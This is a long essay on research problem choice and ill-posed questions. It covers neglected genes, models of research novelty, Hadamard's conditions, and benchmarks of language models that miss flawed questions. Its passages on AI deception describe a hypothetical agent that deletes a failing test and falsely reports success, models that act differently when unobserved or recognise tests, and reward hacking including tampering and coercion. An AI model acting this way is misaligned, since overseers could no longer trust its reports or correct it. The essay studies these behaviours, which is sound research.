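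Existing tools and data are part of it. A laboratory that wants to study a popular gene can probably buy the materials it needs and compare its results with hundreds of others. But this can't fully explain why neglect has lasted so long. Stoeger and colleagues found that 83% of the genes without a full publication already had some data that could guide an experiment, and a quarter had at least three different kinds. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* traced where such genes drop out. They often turn up as hits in experiments that test thousands of genes at once, but researchers then shift their attention towards well-known genes when they summarise the results and write them up. In these cases the laboratory already has the unexpected result and chooses not to pursue it. (AI tools may add to the pull of existing data, since James Evans and colleagues found, according to FQxI's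 *Risky Business*, that they favour tried-and-tested fields.)

Early COVID-19 research followed this pattern even though the disease was new and nobody had spent a career on it. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers mostly ignored human genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already popular before the pandemic. The study came early, so follow-up work on the ignored genes may have been under way.

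A third reason to stay is that expertise may not transfer. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *The pivot penalty in research* that the further scientists move from their own past work, the less impact their new work has. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that novel articles get more citations, because that study measured whether a link was new to the literature, not how far the scientist had moved from past work. For example, a chemist who discovers a new compound in a family they have studied for twenty years has done something novel without pivoting.

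The penalty probably reflects some real loss of skill, since someone new to a field doesn't know which results to distrust or which experiments other people have quietly abandoned. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the preprint, praised the data but raised alternative explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also said the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Selection may also contribute, because people whose old line of work is going badly have more reason to leave it, and they might have had less impact wherever they went. Someone deciding whether to change topic would need to compare moving with how well they would do by staying, which is hard to observe.

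Finally, scientists may crowd onto a problem because they are racing to solve it. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows how this can happen even when every researcher is perfectly informed and the rewards match the social value of the work. It starts with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two researchers working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them, which is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work.

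If both work on the valuable problem, the expected value is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, or 0.75 each. If one moves to the other problem, the mover's expected reward falls to 3/8 × 1 = 0.375 and the colleague's rises to 3/8 × 3 = 1.125. The group's total is still 1.5, but the mover loses half of their expected reward to the colleague, so neither has any reason to move.

If there is a second round, in which both researchers work on the most valuable problem still unsolved, the group does slightly better when they split up in the first round. Its expected total is about 2.55 rather than 2.50, because they can return to the valuable problem if nobody has solved it. But a researcher who works on the valuable problem when the other does too expects 1.25 over the two rounds, while one who moves to a different problem expects only about 0.90. So both choose the valuable problem again, and this time their choice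 lowers the group's expected total.

The loss in this example is tiny. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that in a larger version with many problems, where researchers can't switch after a discovery, the best allocation would produce at most about 20% more value than competition does. They argue that the losses can be much larger when researchers keep moving from one race to the next. Overcrowded problems aren't necessarily the most important ones. If all the problems were equally valuable but some were easier, too many people would work on the easy ones.

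The model is mainly about commercial research, where a patent can go to whoever finishes first. It fits academic science less well when the runner-up can still publish, or when a second team's result is a useful check on the first. It also doesn't explain the neglected genes very well, since a researcher who studied one would face no competition.

### How far should a researcher go?

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2025) built a mathematical model to work out how much novelty would be ideal. They place all the questions in a field along a line, so that questions close together have similar answers. Their example is proteins, which are likely to fold into similar shapes if their chemical sequences are similar. Once researchers know the shape of one protein, they can make a decent guess about its neighbours and a worse one about proteins further away.

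In the model, the answers vary along the line like a random walk. Uncertainty, measured as the variance of the best guess, therefore grows steadily with distance. For a question at distance d beyond the last known answer, it is simply:

uncertainty = d

For a question between two known answers that are X apart, both answers help with the guess, and the uncertainty is lower:

uncertainty = d(X − d) / X

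A question at distance 2 from the nearest known answer has an uncertainty of 2 if it lies beyond everything known. If it lies in the middle of a gap of length 4, the known answer on the other side halves the uncertainty to 2 × (4 − 2) / 4 = 1.

Society uses these guesses to make decisions. Acting on a guess is worth 1 minus the uncertainty, and if the uncertainty is above 1, it is better to do nothing and get 0. (The model has a parameter, q, for how much uncertainty people can tolerate. Here it equals 1, and with any other value the distances below would scale with it.)

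An answer is therefore valuable partly because it improves guesses about other questions. If a researcher answers a question at distance d beyond the last known answer, there is now a gap of length d with a known answer at each end. The average uncertainty inside the gap is d/6, so as long as the gap is no longer than 4, the value of the discovery is:

value = d × (1 − d/6)

A longer gap contains more questions that people can now say something about, but they can say less about each one. When a gap is longer than 4, the uncertainty in the middle is above 1, and people ignore the guesses there.

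| Distance beyond the last known answer | Uncertainty before the discovery | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.15 |

The best distance for a question is 3. At distance 1, people could already guess much of the answer. At distance 6, the answer helps people understand nearby questions but leaves those in the middle of the gap unclear.

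Researchers in the model choose questions at a distance of less than 3 from existing knowledge, because they also have to find the answer. Carnehl and Schneider treat research as a search around the best guess, so for a given chance of success the cost is proportional to the uncertainty. Moving from a distance of 2.5 to 3 raises the value of the discovery by about 3%, from 1.46 to 1.50, but the cost by 20%. A researcher who cares about both will stop somewhere between 2 and 3. The researcher therefore chooses questions slightly too close to existing knowledge, even without career worries, rivals or selfish motives.

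In the model, however, work on familiar ground isn't always timid. A researcher can also answer a question inside an existing gap, which is a better choice than going beyond the frontier if the gap is longer than about 4.3. An answer in the middle of a gap of length 6 is worth about 1.85, while one in the middle of a gap of length 3 is worth only 0.75, half as much as the best discovery beyond the frontier. By this standard, a study of two well-known chemicals could be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on how well people could already have guessed the result, a difference that Foster and colleagues' categories don't capture.

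### When a distant question helps later researchers

Carnehl and Schneider call a question more than 3 beyond the frontier a moonshot. An answer to a moonshot is always worth less on its own than an answer to the question at 3, so the case for moonshots depends on the research that follows.

Suppose the only known answer is at 0. Answering the question at 3 and then the one at 6 produces two discoveries worth 1.50 each, for a total of 3. Leaping straight to 6 is worth 1.15, and going back to answer the question at 3 adds 1.85. The total is the same because people end up knowing the same answers, but the leap delivers less of the benefit early on. If research cost nothing, there would be no point in leaping. Gans (2025) confirms this in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, which uses a simpler version of the model with two periods and no research costs. In that version, the best plan never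 involves leaping ahead and then returning to fill the gap.

The comparison changes once the effort of searching is included. Under the first plan, the second researcher goes 3 beyond the frontier and faces an uncertainty of 3. After a leap to 6, the second researcher works in the middle of a gap, where the uncertainty is 3 × (6 − 3) / 6 = 1.5. The same chance of success then takes half the effort, so the researcher will probably try harder and succeed more often. The leap also improves the choice of questions. Researchers left to themselves take steps shorter than 3, which leave gaps too narrow to be worth filling later. A well-placed distant answer leads them to more useful questions.

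In an earlier version of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider compared a leap of 6 with a step of 3 numerically. If society values each period's benefits at 90% of the previous period's, the leap is better when their cost parameter is between about 0.01 and 2.13. When the cost is lower, researchers choose well enough without help. When it is higher, later researchers will probably fail to fill the gap, leaving the distant answer isolated. With a cost of 1, the leap is better only if society is patient enough to value each period's benefits at more than about 60% of the previous period's.

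At a cost of 1, the best leap is between 5 and 6, and a single later researcher can fill the gap. At a cost of 0.1, the best leap is between 8 and 9, and filling the gap takes two researchers. So even a worthwhile moonshot should land close enough for somebody to connect it to existing knowledge fairly soon. A moonshot is less useful in a field that already has wide gaps, since researchers can get more from filling those.

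These comparisons overstate the value of moonshots because they assume that the first discovery succeeds. A researcher aiming at 6 faces twice the uncertainty of one aiming at 3, and a failure leaves nothing for anyone to build on. Researchers in the model can't publish failures, so the next one starts with the same knowledge and can search in the same place and fail in the same way.

Nobody in the model would attempt a moonshot without being paid for it. Cheaper research doesn't help enough, because even a researcher with no costs would stop at 3. A funder has to reward distant discoveries directly, for example with prizes, and that may be difficult to do well. In an abstract reproduced on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus argue that firms race towards easy projects and that common policies such as patents and prizes can make the direction of research worse. To set the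 right rewards, a policymaker would need to know about inventions that nobody is going to make. Gans finds that rewarding scientists by citations leads them to fill in too many gaps if the system gives a lot of credit for contributions that share the credit with earlier work.

Other research suggests that fields take too few risks. Carnehl and Schneider cite a 2015 study by Rzhetsky and colleagues, which built on the work in biomedical chemistry and used simulations to show how risk-taking speeds up the growth of knowledge. But a strategy that finds new chemical links faster doesn't necessarily find the ones people need.

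The same is true of Carnehl and Schneider's model, which treats every question as equally important. It also assumes that the questions already exist in order and that everyone can see how far each one is from what is known. Real researchers often have to discover the question first, and may be quite wrong about how far away it is. I would not take the number 3 as advice. The more useful lesson is that a researcher can choose sensibly, given the effort required, and still leave later researchers worse off than a bolder choice would have.

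### In defence of soluble problems

Many scientists would say there is nothing wrong with choosing problems they can solve. The biologist Peter Medawar wrote in 1967 that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." An important but hopeless problem will use up years of work and produce nothing. Someone looking for an excuse could misread Medawar's rule as advice to choose whatever is easiest. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their own field has made that mistake.

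The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn defended familiar problems for a different reason. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they accept a shared theory and use it to solve puzzles that they expect to have solutions. This narrow focus lets a community study a small area in far more detail than it otherwise would. It also makes people better at noticing when something is wrong, because they know precisely what to expect. Simon's surprise at the Milwaukee playground budget is a small example. On this view, having many people work on the same problem may eventually lead a field to discover that its theory is false.

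Carnehl and Schneider quote Medawar's rule, and the researcher in their model roughly follows it, weighing the value of an answer against the difficulty of finding it. The researcher's choices are still too cautious for the field as a whole, because the researcher ignores how much a more distant answer would help others. I think this is the best objection to Medawar's rule, but it doesn't show that an individual scientist, especially one who needs a job next year, should ignore the rule.

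He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed three decades of discoveries about how the genes and proteins of baker's yeast interact. Important subjects tended to get attention earlier, which gives some support to the defence that scientists choose well. But scientists also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, and He and Zhang concluded that this slowed the pace of innovation.

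Stoeger and colleagues found a similar mixture in human genes. They used two signs of importance that don't depend on how popular a gene is: whether people can tolerate mutations that disable it, and whether surveys of the whole genome have linked it to a disease or other trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as others to show these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

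The two ratios are not directly comparable, so they don't show that popular genes get three or four times more attention than they deserve. Stoeger and colleagues grouped the genes by how much attention they received, so the groups were bound to differ a lot in attention, regardless of the genes' importance. A gene four times as likely to matter also doesn't necessarily deserve four times as many papers. It might deserve 13 times as many if good tools make each study of it more informative, or no further papers if the first hundred have answered the main questions.

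Their predictions of research funding have a similar weakness. A model based mostly on the genes' basic features and when scientists first studied their equivalents in other species predicted NIH spending fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.43 for a model based only on known links between genes and diseases. The gap may mean that funding depends more on convenience than on medical need, but the comparison can't cleanly separate the two motives, because some of the basic features measure how much harm mutations in the gene do, which is also a sign of importance.

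Scientists can also have good reasons for leaving a connection unexplored. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and do so faster when the facts started out close together in the citation network. The study interprets this as a sign that past discoveries steer later ones away from the best choices, but acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources or interest to test other combinations, or may have tested them and found nothing. Stoeger and colleagues themselves warn that simply studying little-known genes might not be very informative.

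Crowding is hardest to defend when problems that look both important and soluble still attract nobody. The gene C1orf106 was one such problem. Stoeger and colleagues identify other genes that usually cause harm when mutations disable them, that laboratories can study with existing methods, and that remain almost unknown. By Medawar's rule, somebody should work on them. At least some of the crowding in human genetics is therefore probably wasteful, though these cases don't show how much.

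To measure the waste, researchers would need to compare how much one more study adds for a crowded gene and for a neglected one. Average citations can't show this, partly because a paper on a popular gene has more people who might cite it. A funder could find out more by choosing neglected genes with good evidence of importance, assigning some of them at random to laboratories that would otherwise have studied popular ones, and tracking what both groups discover. The funder would also have to count failures and probably wait ten years or more, because the first laboratory to study a gene has to build tools that later ones will use.

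## How can you tell that a question is ill-posed?

Researchers can work for years on a question that has no answer as stated, and more data may only add to their confusion. By contrast, experiments can at least answer "What does this gene do?", even if a laboratory that studies a neglected gene may learn very little. Finding the fault in a question before the experiments start saves work, and mathematicians have a precise account of what to look for.

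### Hadamard's conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. Continuity means you can keep the change in the solution as small as you like by keeping the change in the data small enough.

"Find a real number whose square is −1" has no solution. "Two numbers add up to 10. What is the first?" has endless solutions. Failures of continuity are harder to spot. Suppose ice holds both ends of a metal rod at 0 degrees, and you have measured the temperature everywhere along it. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and in suitable units a wave with n humps shrinks over a time t to this fraction of its size:

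fraction remaining = e^(−n²t)

Measurement errors shrink in the same way, so predicting the rod's later temperature is a well-posed problem. To work out its earlier temperature, you have to multiply by e^(n²t) instead. Over one unit of time, an error in the five-hump wave grows by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion, so an error of a billionth of a degree today becomes an error of 72 degrees in the past. Errors in waves with more humps grow even faster, so no thermometer is accurate enough to recover the earlier temperature.

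Sometimes you can fix an ill-posed question by changing it slightly. If two mountains 50 kilometres apart are almost equally high, correcting one height by a centimetre may move the answer to "Where is the highest point?" by 50 kilometres, but it changes the answer to "How high is the highest point?" by at most a centimetre. Similarly, if two AI models have almost equal scores on an honesty test, adding a few test items can reverse the answer to "Which model is more honest?" but will hardly affect the difference between their scores.

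Hadamard's first two conditions apply fairly directly to empirical questions. A question has no true answer if it rests on a false assumption, and it has too many if its terms are vague or it leaves out necessary information. The continuity condition needs more care, because the answer to a well-posed question can change abruptly. For example, water is liquid just above 0 degrees and freezes just below it. Instability is a fault in the question only when the answer depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which of two synonyms the experimenter used.

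Scientists also can't usually be sure that a question about the world has an answer until the work is well advanced, whereas mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem has exactly one solution before anybody finds it.

### What a question takes for granted

Philosophers call the assumptions built into a question its presuppositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers, including Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel in 1976, hold that you can equate a simple question with its possible answers. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a university course page, says that a question presupposes whatever its possible direct answers presuppose. This suggests that you can find a question's presuppositions by writing down its possible answers and looking for what they all take for granted.

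Answers to "At which stage of training does sycophancy arise?", such as "while the model learns to predict text" or "while it learns to be an assistant", all assume a single behaviour that begins once. Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different histories, so none of these answers could be right. Belnap (1969), in *Questions*, said that such questions "fail to arise". The useful response is to reject the assumption, because picking the least bad answer misses the main finding.

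Assumptions are easier to miss in yes-or-no questions. "Has the new training stopped the model from flattering users?" sounds neutral, but either answer suggests that the model used to flatter them.

Being unable to think of an answer is not good evidence that a question is ill-posed. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who began writing about unanswerable questions in the 1960s, pointed out that people get stuck on some questions because there is no right answer, and on others because they can't think of it, sometimes because it requires ideas they don't have. One of his examples of the second kind was why a kettle hums just before the water boils. An astronomer in 1700 who wondered what keeps the sun hot was asking a well-posed question, but could not have come up with the answer, nuclear fusion. Both kinds of failure feel the same to the person who is stuck, so telling them apart requires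 examining the question itself.

### Five tests and a question about deception

These tests draw on Hadamard's conditions and the idea of presupposition, and add what an experimenter needs:

1. Is everything that the question takes for granted true?
2. Does the key term have a fixed meaning?
3. Would two competent people agree on what counts as an answer?
4. Could any result that researchers can obtain change the answer?
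5. Does the answer survive small changes in wording or measurement?

Take the question "Does this model want to deceive us?", which a developer might reasonably ask before releasing a chatbot.

Most people would be reassured if the answer to "Does the model want to deceive us?" were "no". But "no" is true of anything that has no wants, and a model without wants could still regularly mislead its users. Both "yes" and "no" also suggest that the model has one settled disposition. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, so the same model might be scrupulous as a medical assistant and misleading as a sales agent. The word "us" covers users, developers and safety testers, and a model might treat each group differently.

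The key terms are also ambiguous. "Deceive" could mean saying something false, saying something that conflicts with the model's own information, or trying to give someone a false belief. A model that repeats a common misconception does only the first. A model can also create a false belief using only true statements, for example by listing a product's strengths without mentioning that it was recalled. "Want" is even less clear, since it could refer to a tendency that shows up in many situations, a goal represented inside the network, or something like a felt desire.

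When a question is ill-posed, two competent people may disagree about the answer even with the same evidence. Suppose a coding agent can't make a test pass, deletes the test, and reports that all tests pass. One researcher calls this deception. Another thinks the agent learned to write such reports because they earned high scores in training, and that it has no view about what the reader will believe. Both accept every fact in the record, but they disagree about what would settle whether the agent was deceptive.

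Two people can check for this with little effort by labeling the same transcripts separately, but their raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose each person labels 15 of 100 transcripts as deceptive, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they labeled at random at those rates, they would still agree on about 74 or 75. Both labeled only five transcripts as deceptive, while 20 others got that label from just one of them, so they don't share a definition.

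Whether any obtainable result could change the answer is probably the most important test for deception. A result should change your mind only if it is more likely under one answer than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model is deceptive / chance of the result if it is not)

An honest model will deny wanting to deceive anyone, and so will a competent deceiver. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the denial is worthless as evidence. Staged situations in which lying would benefit the model can provide better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deceptive model makes a certain false statement in 30% of these situations, while an honest one makes it by mistake in 2%. One false statement multiplies the odds that the model is deceptive by 15. Ten independent situations without a false statement divide those odds by about 29.

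These calculations depend on the model not recognising the staged situations. If a deceptive model can recognise them, and makes false statements in them only as often as an honest one does, the ratio goes back to 1 and even a thousand clean results give no evidence about whether the model is deceptive. Cotra conceded this difficulty in the essay. It arises partly from the limits of current instruments, so a question that fails this test today may pass it after somebody invents a better way to look inside a model.

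The remaining test is whether small changes to the experiment greatly change the answer. An experimenter could reword the instructions, use a different judge to label the transcripts, or ask "Was your report accurate?" instead of "Did you lie?" If the measured rate of deception moves from 3% to 40%, the model has no single rate that a developer could put in a safety report. If it stays between 3% and 5%, the exact wording probably doesn't matter much.

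### Questions that experiments could answer

One could instead ask, "When a false answer would earn this model a higher score, how often does it contradict an answer it otherwise gives reliably?" The experimenter asks several hundred factual questions in neutral conditions, repeats them in different words, and keeps the ones the model consistently gets right. The experimenter then asks those questions again after giving the model a role that rewards a false answer, such as selling a product with a known defect. Two people could easily agree on how to count the contradictions. The measure leaves out true but misleading statements, convenient omissions, and any topic where nobody knows the right answer. It also can't show why the model gave a false answer.

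A second possible question is whether the model makes more false reports about its work when it has been given reason to believe that nobody will check. To test this, the experimenter gives the model pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the instructions mention a later review. A clear difference would be worrying, because we would expect it from a model that adjusts its honesty to the risk of being caught. But a model that lies equally often in both conditions would show no difference, and neither would one that realises both tasks are tests. A difference could also arise because the warning about a review makes the model more careful.

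The third question concerns the model's internal activity: "Can a detector trained on known false statements predict new ones, in kinds of situation that it was not trained on?" Testing on new kinds of situation matters because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising the topic. A good result would be useful even if nothing in the model's words indicated that a statement was false. It would not show that the signal causes the false statements, or that the detector would work on a more capable model.

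None of these three questions mentions wanting, so a developer could get reassuring answers to all of them and still reasonably worry about the original question. It makes sense to keep the original question next to its replacements and decide in advance which results would change anyone's mind about it. If no result would, answering the replacements is a separate research project.

### When a faulty question is worth pursuing

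Applying these tests strictly would have stopped a good deal of successful science. A CT scanner, for example, has to work backwards from X-ray measurements to the tissue the X-rays passed through. This problem fails the continuity condition, although Hadamard thought that problems describing real physical situations would meet his conditions. Engineers solve the problem by adding assumptions, such as that neighbouring points usually contain similar tissue. The picture then depends partly on the assumptions, but doctors can still use it.

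Questions with false assumptions can be productive too. The phlogiston puzzle that Lavoisier started from was about a substance that doesn't exist. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the aether. They calculated that turning their apparatus should shift a pattern of light and dark bands by about 0.4 of a band's width, but they observed less than a twentieth of that shift. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea of an aether.

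In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo argues that norms against inquiring into questions without true answers are too restrictive, because everyone starts out partly mistaken. Falbo proposes ruling out an inquiry only if it is rational to be sure that it won't improve your understanding of the question. Michelson and Morley's inquiry is clearly allowed under this norm, even though their question has no true answer of the kind they were looking for.

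Their experiment was useful because the question failed only the test about assumptions. Other physicists agreed on what a shift would mean, the instrument could detect it, and the result did not depend on how anyone phrased the question, so the measurement could expose the false assumption. "Does this model want to deceive us?" is a much worse question, because if people can't agree on what would count as an answer, no result can show them that they assumed something false. A false assumption is often acceptable in early research if the rest of the question is clear enough for an experiment to reveal it.

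But a definition can become precise too early. Lavoisier believed that oxygen made acids acidic, and he named it from the Greek for "acid-former". This gave chemists a precise definition of an acid, and some spent years looking for the oxygen in muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid. In 1810 Humphry Davy argued that it contained none. Chemists had recognized acids by their sour taste and their effect on plant dyes, and these vague signs turned out to be a better guide than the definition.

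Alignment researchers could make the same mistake with deception. If the field defined deception as "contradicting an answer that the model otherwise gives reliably", developers could train that behaviour away and leave models that still mislead people through what they include and emphasise. The remaining deception would be harder to see. A sensible precaution is to define a term only for one experiment, then run a second experiment with a different definition and check whether the results agree.

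These historical examples are famous cases, which usually leave out the failures, so they can make vague questions look better than they are. But they do show that using the tests as a filter at the start of a project would be a mistake. Much good research begins with ill-structured problems, and researchers work out how to judge success along the way. A failed test is more useful for deciding what to do next. If researchers can't agree on which transcripts show deception, they should probably read more transcripts together before they build a benchmark.

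### Do language models notice missing information?

Researchers now ask language models many of their questions, so it matters whether a model will flag an ill-posed one. The simplest test is to remove a necessary fact from a question and see whether the model answers anyway. Researchers use the term "abstention" for a response that gives no definite answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for the missing fact.

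*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, some with missing information and others with false premises, outdated facts or unknown answers. It found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models still abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked needed information, although they did very well on questions that had it.

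People seem to be better at this. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave 126 people a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Some questions were school maths problems with one quantity removed, and others were common-sense questions. Participants chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then explained their choice. They identified the unanswerable questions at well above chance, though less accurately than the answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both kinds.

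Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, abstained less reliably than the people did. The comparison somewhat favored the people, who had seen examples of both kinds of question and had to decide explicitly whether each one was answerable. The models were warned that information might be missing, but they had to bring it up themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

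### False theorems and faulty problems

A question can contain all the information it needs and still rest on a false premise. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered theorems from recent mathematics competitions to make them false, then asked models to prove them. According to INSAIT's announcement of the work, experts verified all 504 false theorems. Models were more likely to accept a false premise when they struggled with the original problem.

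*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor called BrokenArXiv, which uses 87 statements from the summaries of new research papers. Each statement has been altered so that it must be false if the paper is right, for instance by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The same models also took the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, where they had to prove true statements.

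| Model | Olympiad score | Avoided "proving" a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 9.2% |

A model that couldn't detect any of the false statements could still have passed every item by admitting that it had no proof, so the low scores mainly show overconfidence. Models with better olympiad scores generally also did better on the false statements, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by three points on the olympiad test and 34 on the false statements. Both are older than OpenAI's current models, and since scores can change that much between two versions, these results may already be out of date.

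These faults were inserted on purpose. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses problems whose flaws arose naturally. Son and colleagues paid mathematicians and students to write original problems, each with a full solution and a final answer. Reviewers rejected some because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer, and 99 such problems became a test in which a model scores only if it diagnoses the flaw. Presumably the writers thought these problems were fine, so their flaws are closer to the mistakes researchers make in their own questions.

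The best model, GLM-5, found the flaw 49.5% of the time on average. GPT-5 found it 43.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B only 2.7%. Skill at solving problems was a poor guide to skill at finding flaws. GLM-5 solved just 9.6% of the benchmark's hard, valid problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% but found only 41.4% of the flaws. The models were also inconsistent. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts for 73.7% of the problems, so it may be worth asking a model about a doubtful question more than once. These scores are hard to judge because the human teams in the study attempted only valid problems.

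Other faulty questions don't make sense at all. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a test of 100 questions that combine real terms from fields such as medicine and finance in meaningless ways. Across 88 model versions and settings, the share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude models took the top 11 places, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 37%.

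This scoring has weaknesses. Three AI models graded the responses and agreed only about 80% of the time, and one of the three was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. The test also contains only nonsense questions, so a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score. Still, disagreement among the judges can't explain a range as wide as 2% to 91%.

Claude models do well here, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 4.5% on BrokenArXiv. Recognising that a question combines terms in a meaningless way requires general knowledge of the field. A false research statement can look normal, so to catch it the model has to notice that its own proof doesn't work. A model that recognises meaningless questions may therefore still miss false statements.

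### Does more reasoning help?

More reasoning helps models solve valid problems, but it does not reliably help them notice faulty ones. Son and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B a higher reasoning setting and a budget five times as large. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but they found no comparable improvement on the faulty problems. Arena reports that turning reasoning on made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense.

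In 2025 Fan and colleagues reported, in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, that reasoning models produce unusually long responses when a question lacks a necessary fact. Tsvilodub and colleagues found fairly weak evidence of a similar pattern, with an 85% probability that the models' reasoning was longer on unanswerable questions. More strikingly, they found that the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but usually kept reasoning after that.

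Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so models allowed to reason for longer use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. Consistent with this, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the gap between answering well and abstaining well was much larger in reasoning models than in ordinary versions of the same models. However, that gap also grows when reasoning training improves the answers and leaves abstention unchanged, so its size exaggerates any harm to abstention.

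If training causes the problem, different training should reduce it, and several groups have shown that it can. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded small models for correct final responses and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions did not overlap but came from the same two collections, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with these kinds of fault.

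Noticing a fault in a question and acting on it are also partly separate skills. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* reports that standard reinforcement learning improved both, but models still sometimes identified missing information and then gave a definite answer. This is a reason for researchers to ask a model what a question assumes before asking for the answer, although none of these experiments tested that advice on research questions.

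When a question lacks a necessary fact, asking for the fact or giving an answer that depends on it can be more helpful than abstaining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trained models to choose among these three responses. The trained models handled missing premises better and remained competitive on ordinary problems. They did not learn to look for the missing information themselves, as a good research assistant often would.

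Most of this training uses mathematical or logical problems with a piece removed, so supplying the missing fact would always repair the question. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which trained models to stop and ask in such cases, acknowledges that in many open-ended tasks the missing premises are people's goals and trade-offs. "Does this model want to deceive us?" is closer to that kind of question. A model could help by listing the question's assumptions or several possible meanings of "deceive", but it couldn't ask for a fact that would settle which meaning the developer ought to care about.

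## How have worries about AI been turned into research problems?

Alignment researchers often start from worries that no experiment can resolve as stated, such as whether a model wants to deceive us. Three attempts to turn such worries into research problems date from 2016, 2021 and 2023, long enough ago that we can see what each formulation captured and what people later did with it.

### The cleaning robot

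By 2016, much public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that these scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, and that it was usually more productive to discuss accidents as practical problems with modern machine learning. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that the designer did not intend and that comes from a flaw in the system's specification or training.

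Amodei and colleagues asked where in the process of building an AI system things go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or know the right one but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. Even with the right objective, the system may learn badly from limited data. They derived five problems from this and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

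| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

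Reward hacking is one example. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, the designer's formula assigns them a number called the reward, and training strengthens the actions that earn a high reward. A reward hack scores well on the formula but defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up, for instance, can make more messes to clean. Real systems had already done similar things. An evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

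Amodei and colleagues suggested that wrong objectives have general causes, beyond individual designers' mistakes, that researchers could study. One cause is that the reward usually depends on what the system can observe, and the cleaning robot sees only part of the office. Another is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. A robot that uses more bleach may normally be cleaning more, but if it earns reward for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. A third cause is that some physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with that device. If a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person. This is close to the extreme scenarios the paper had set aside, but here it follows from an ordinary feature of reinforcement learning.

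The proposed remedies were specific enough for people to find their faults. A cap on the reward would stop a robot from pursuing a very large but unlikely reward, but not from closing its eyes. Developers could also plant a weakness in the system as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat elsewhere.

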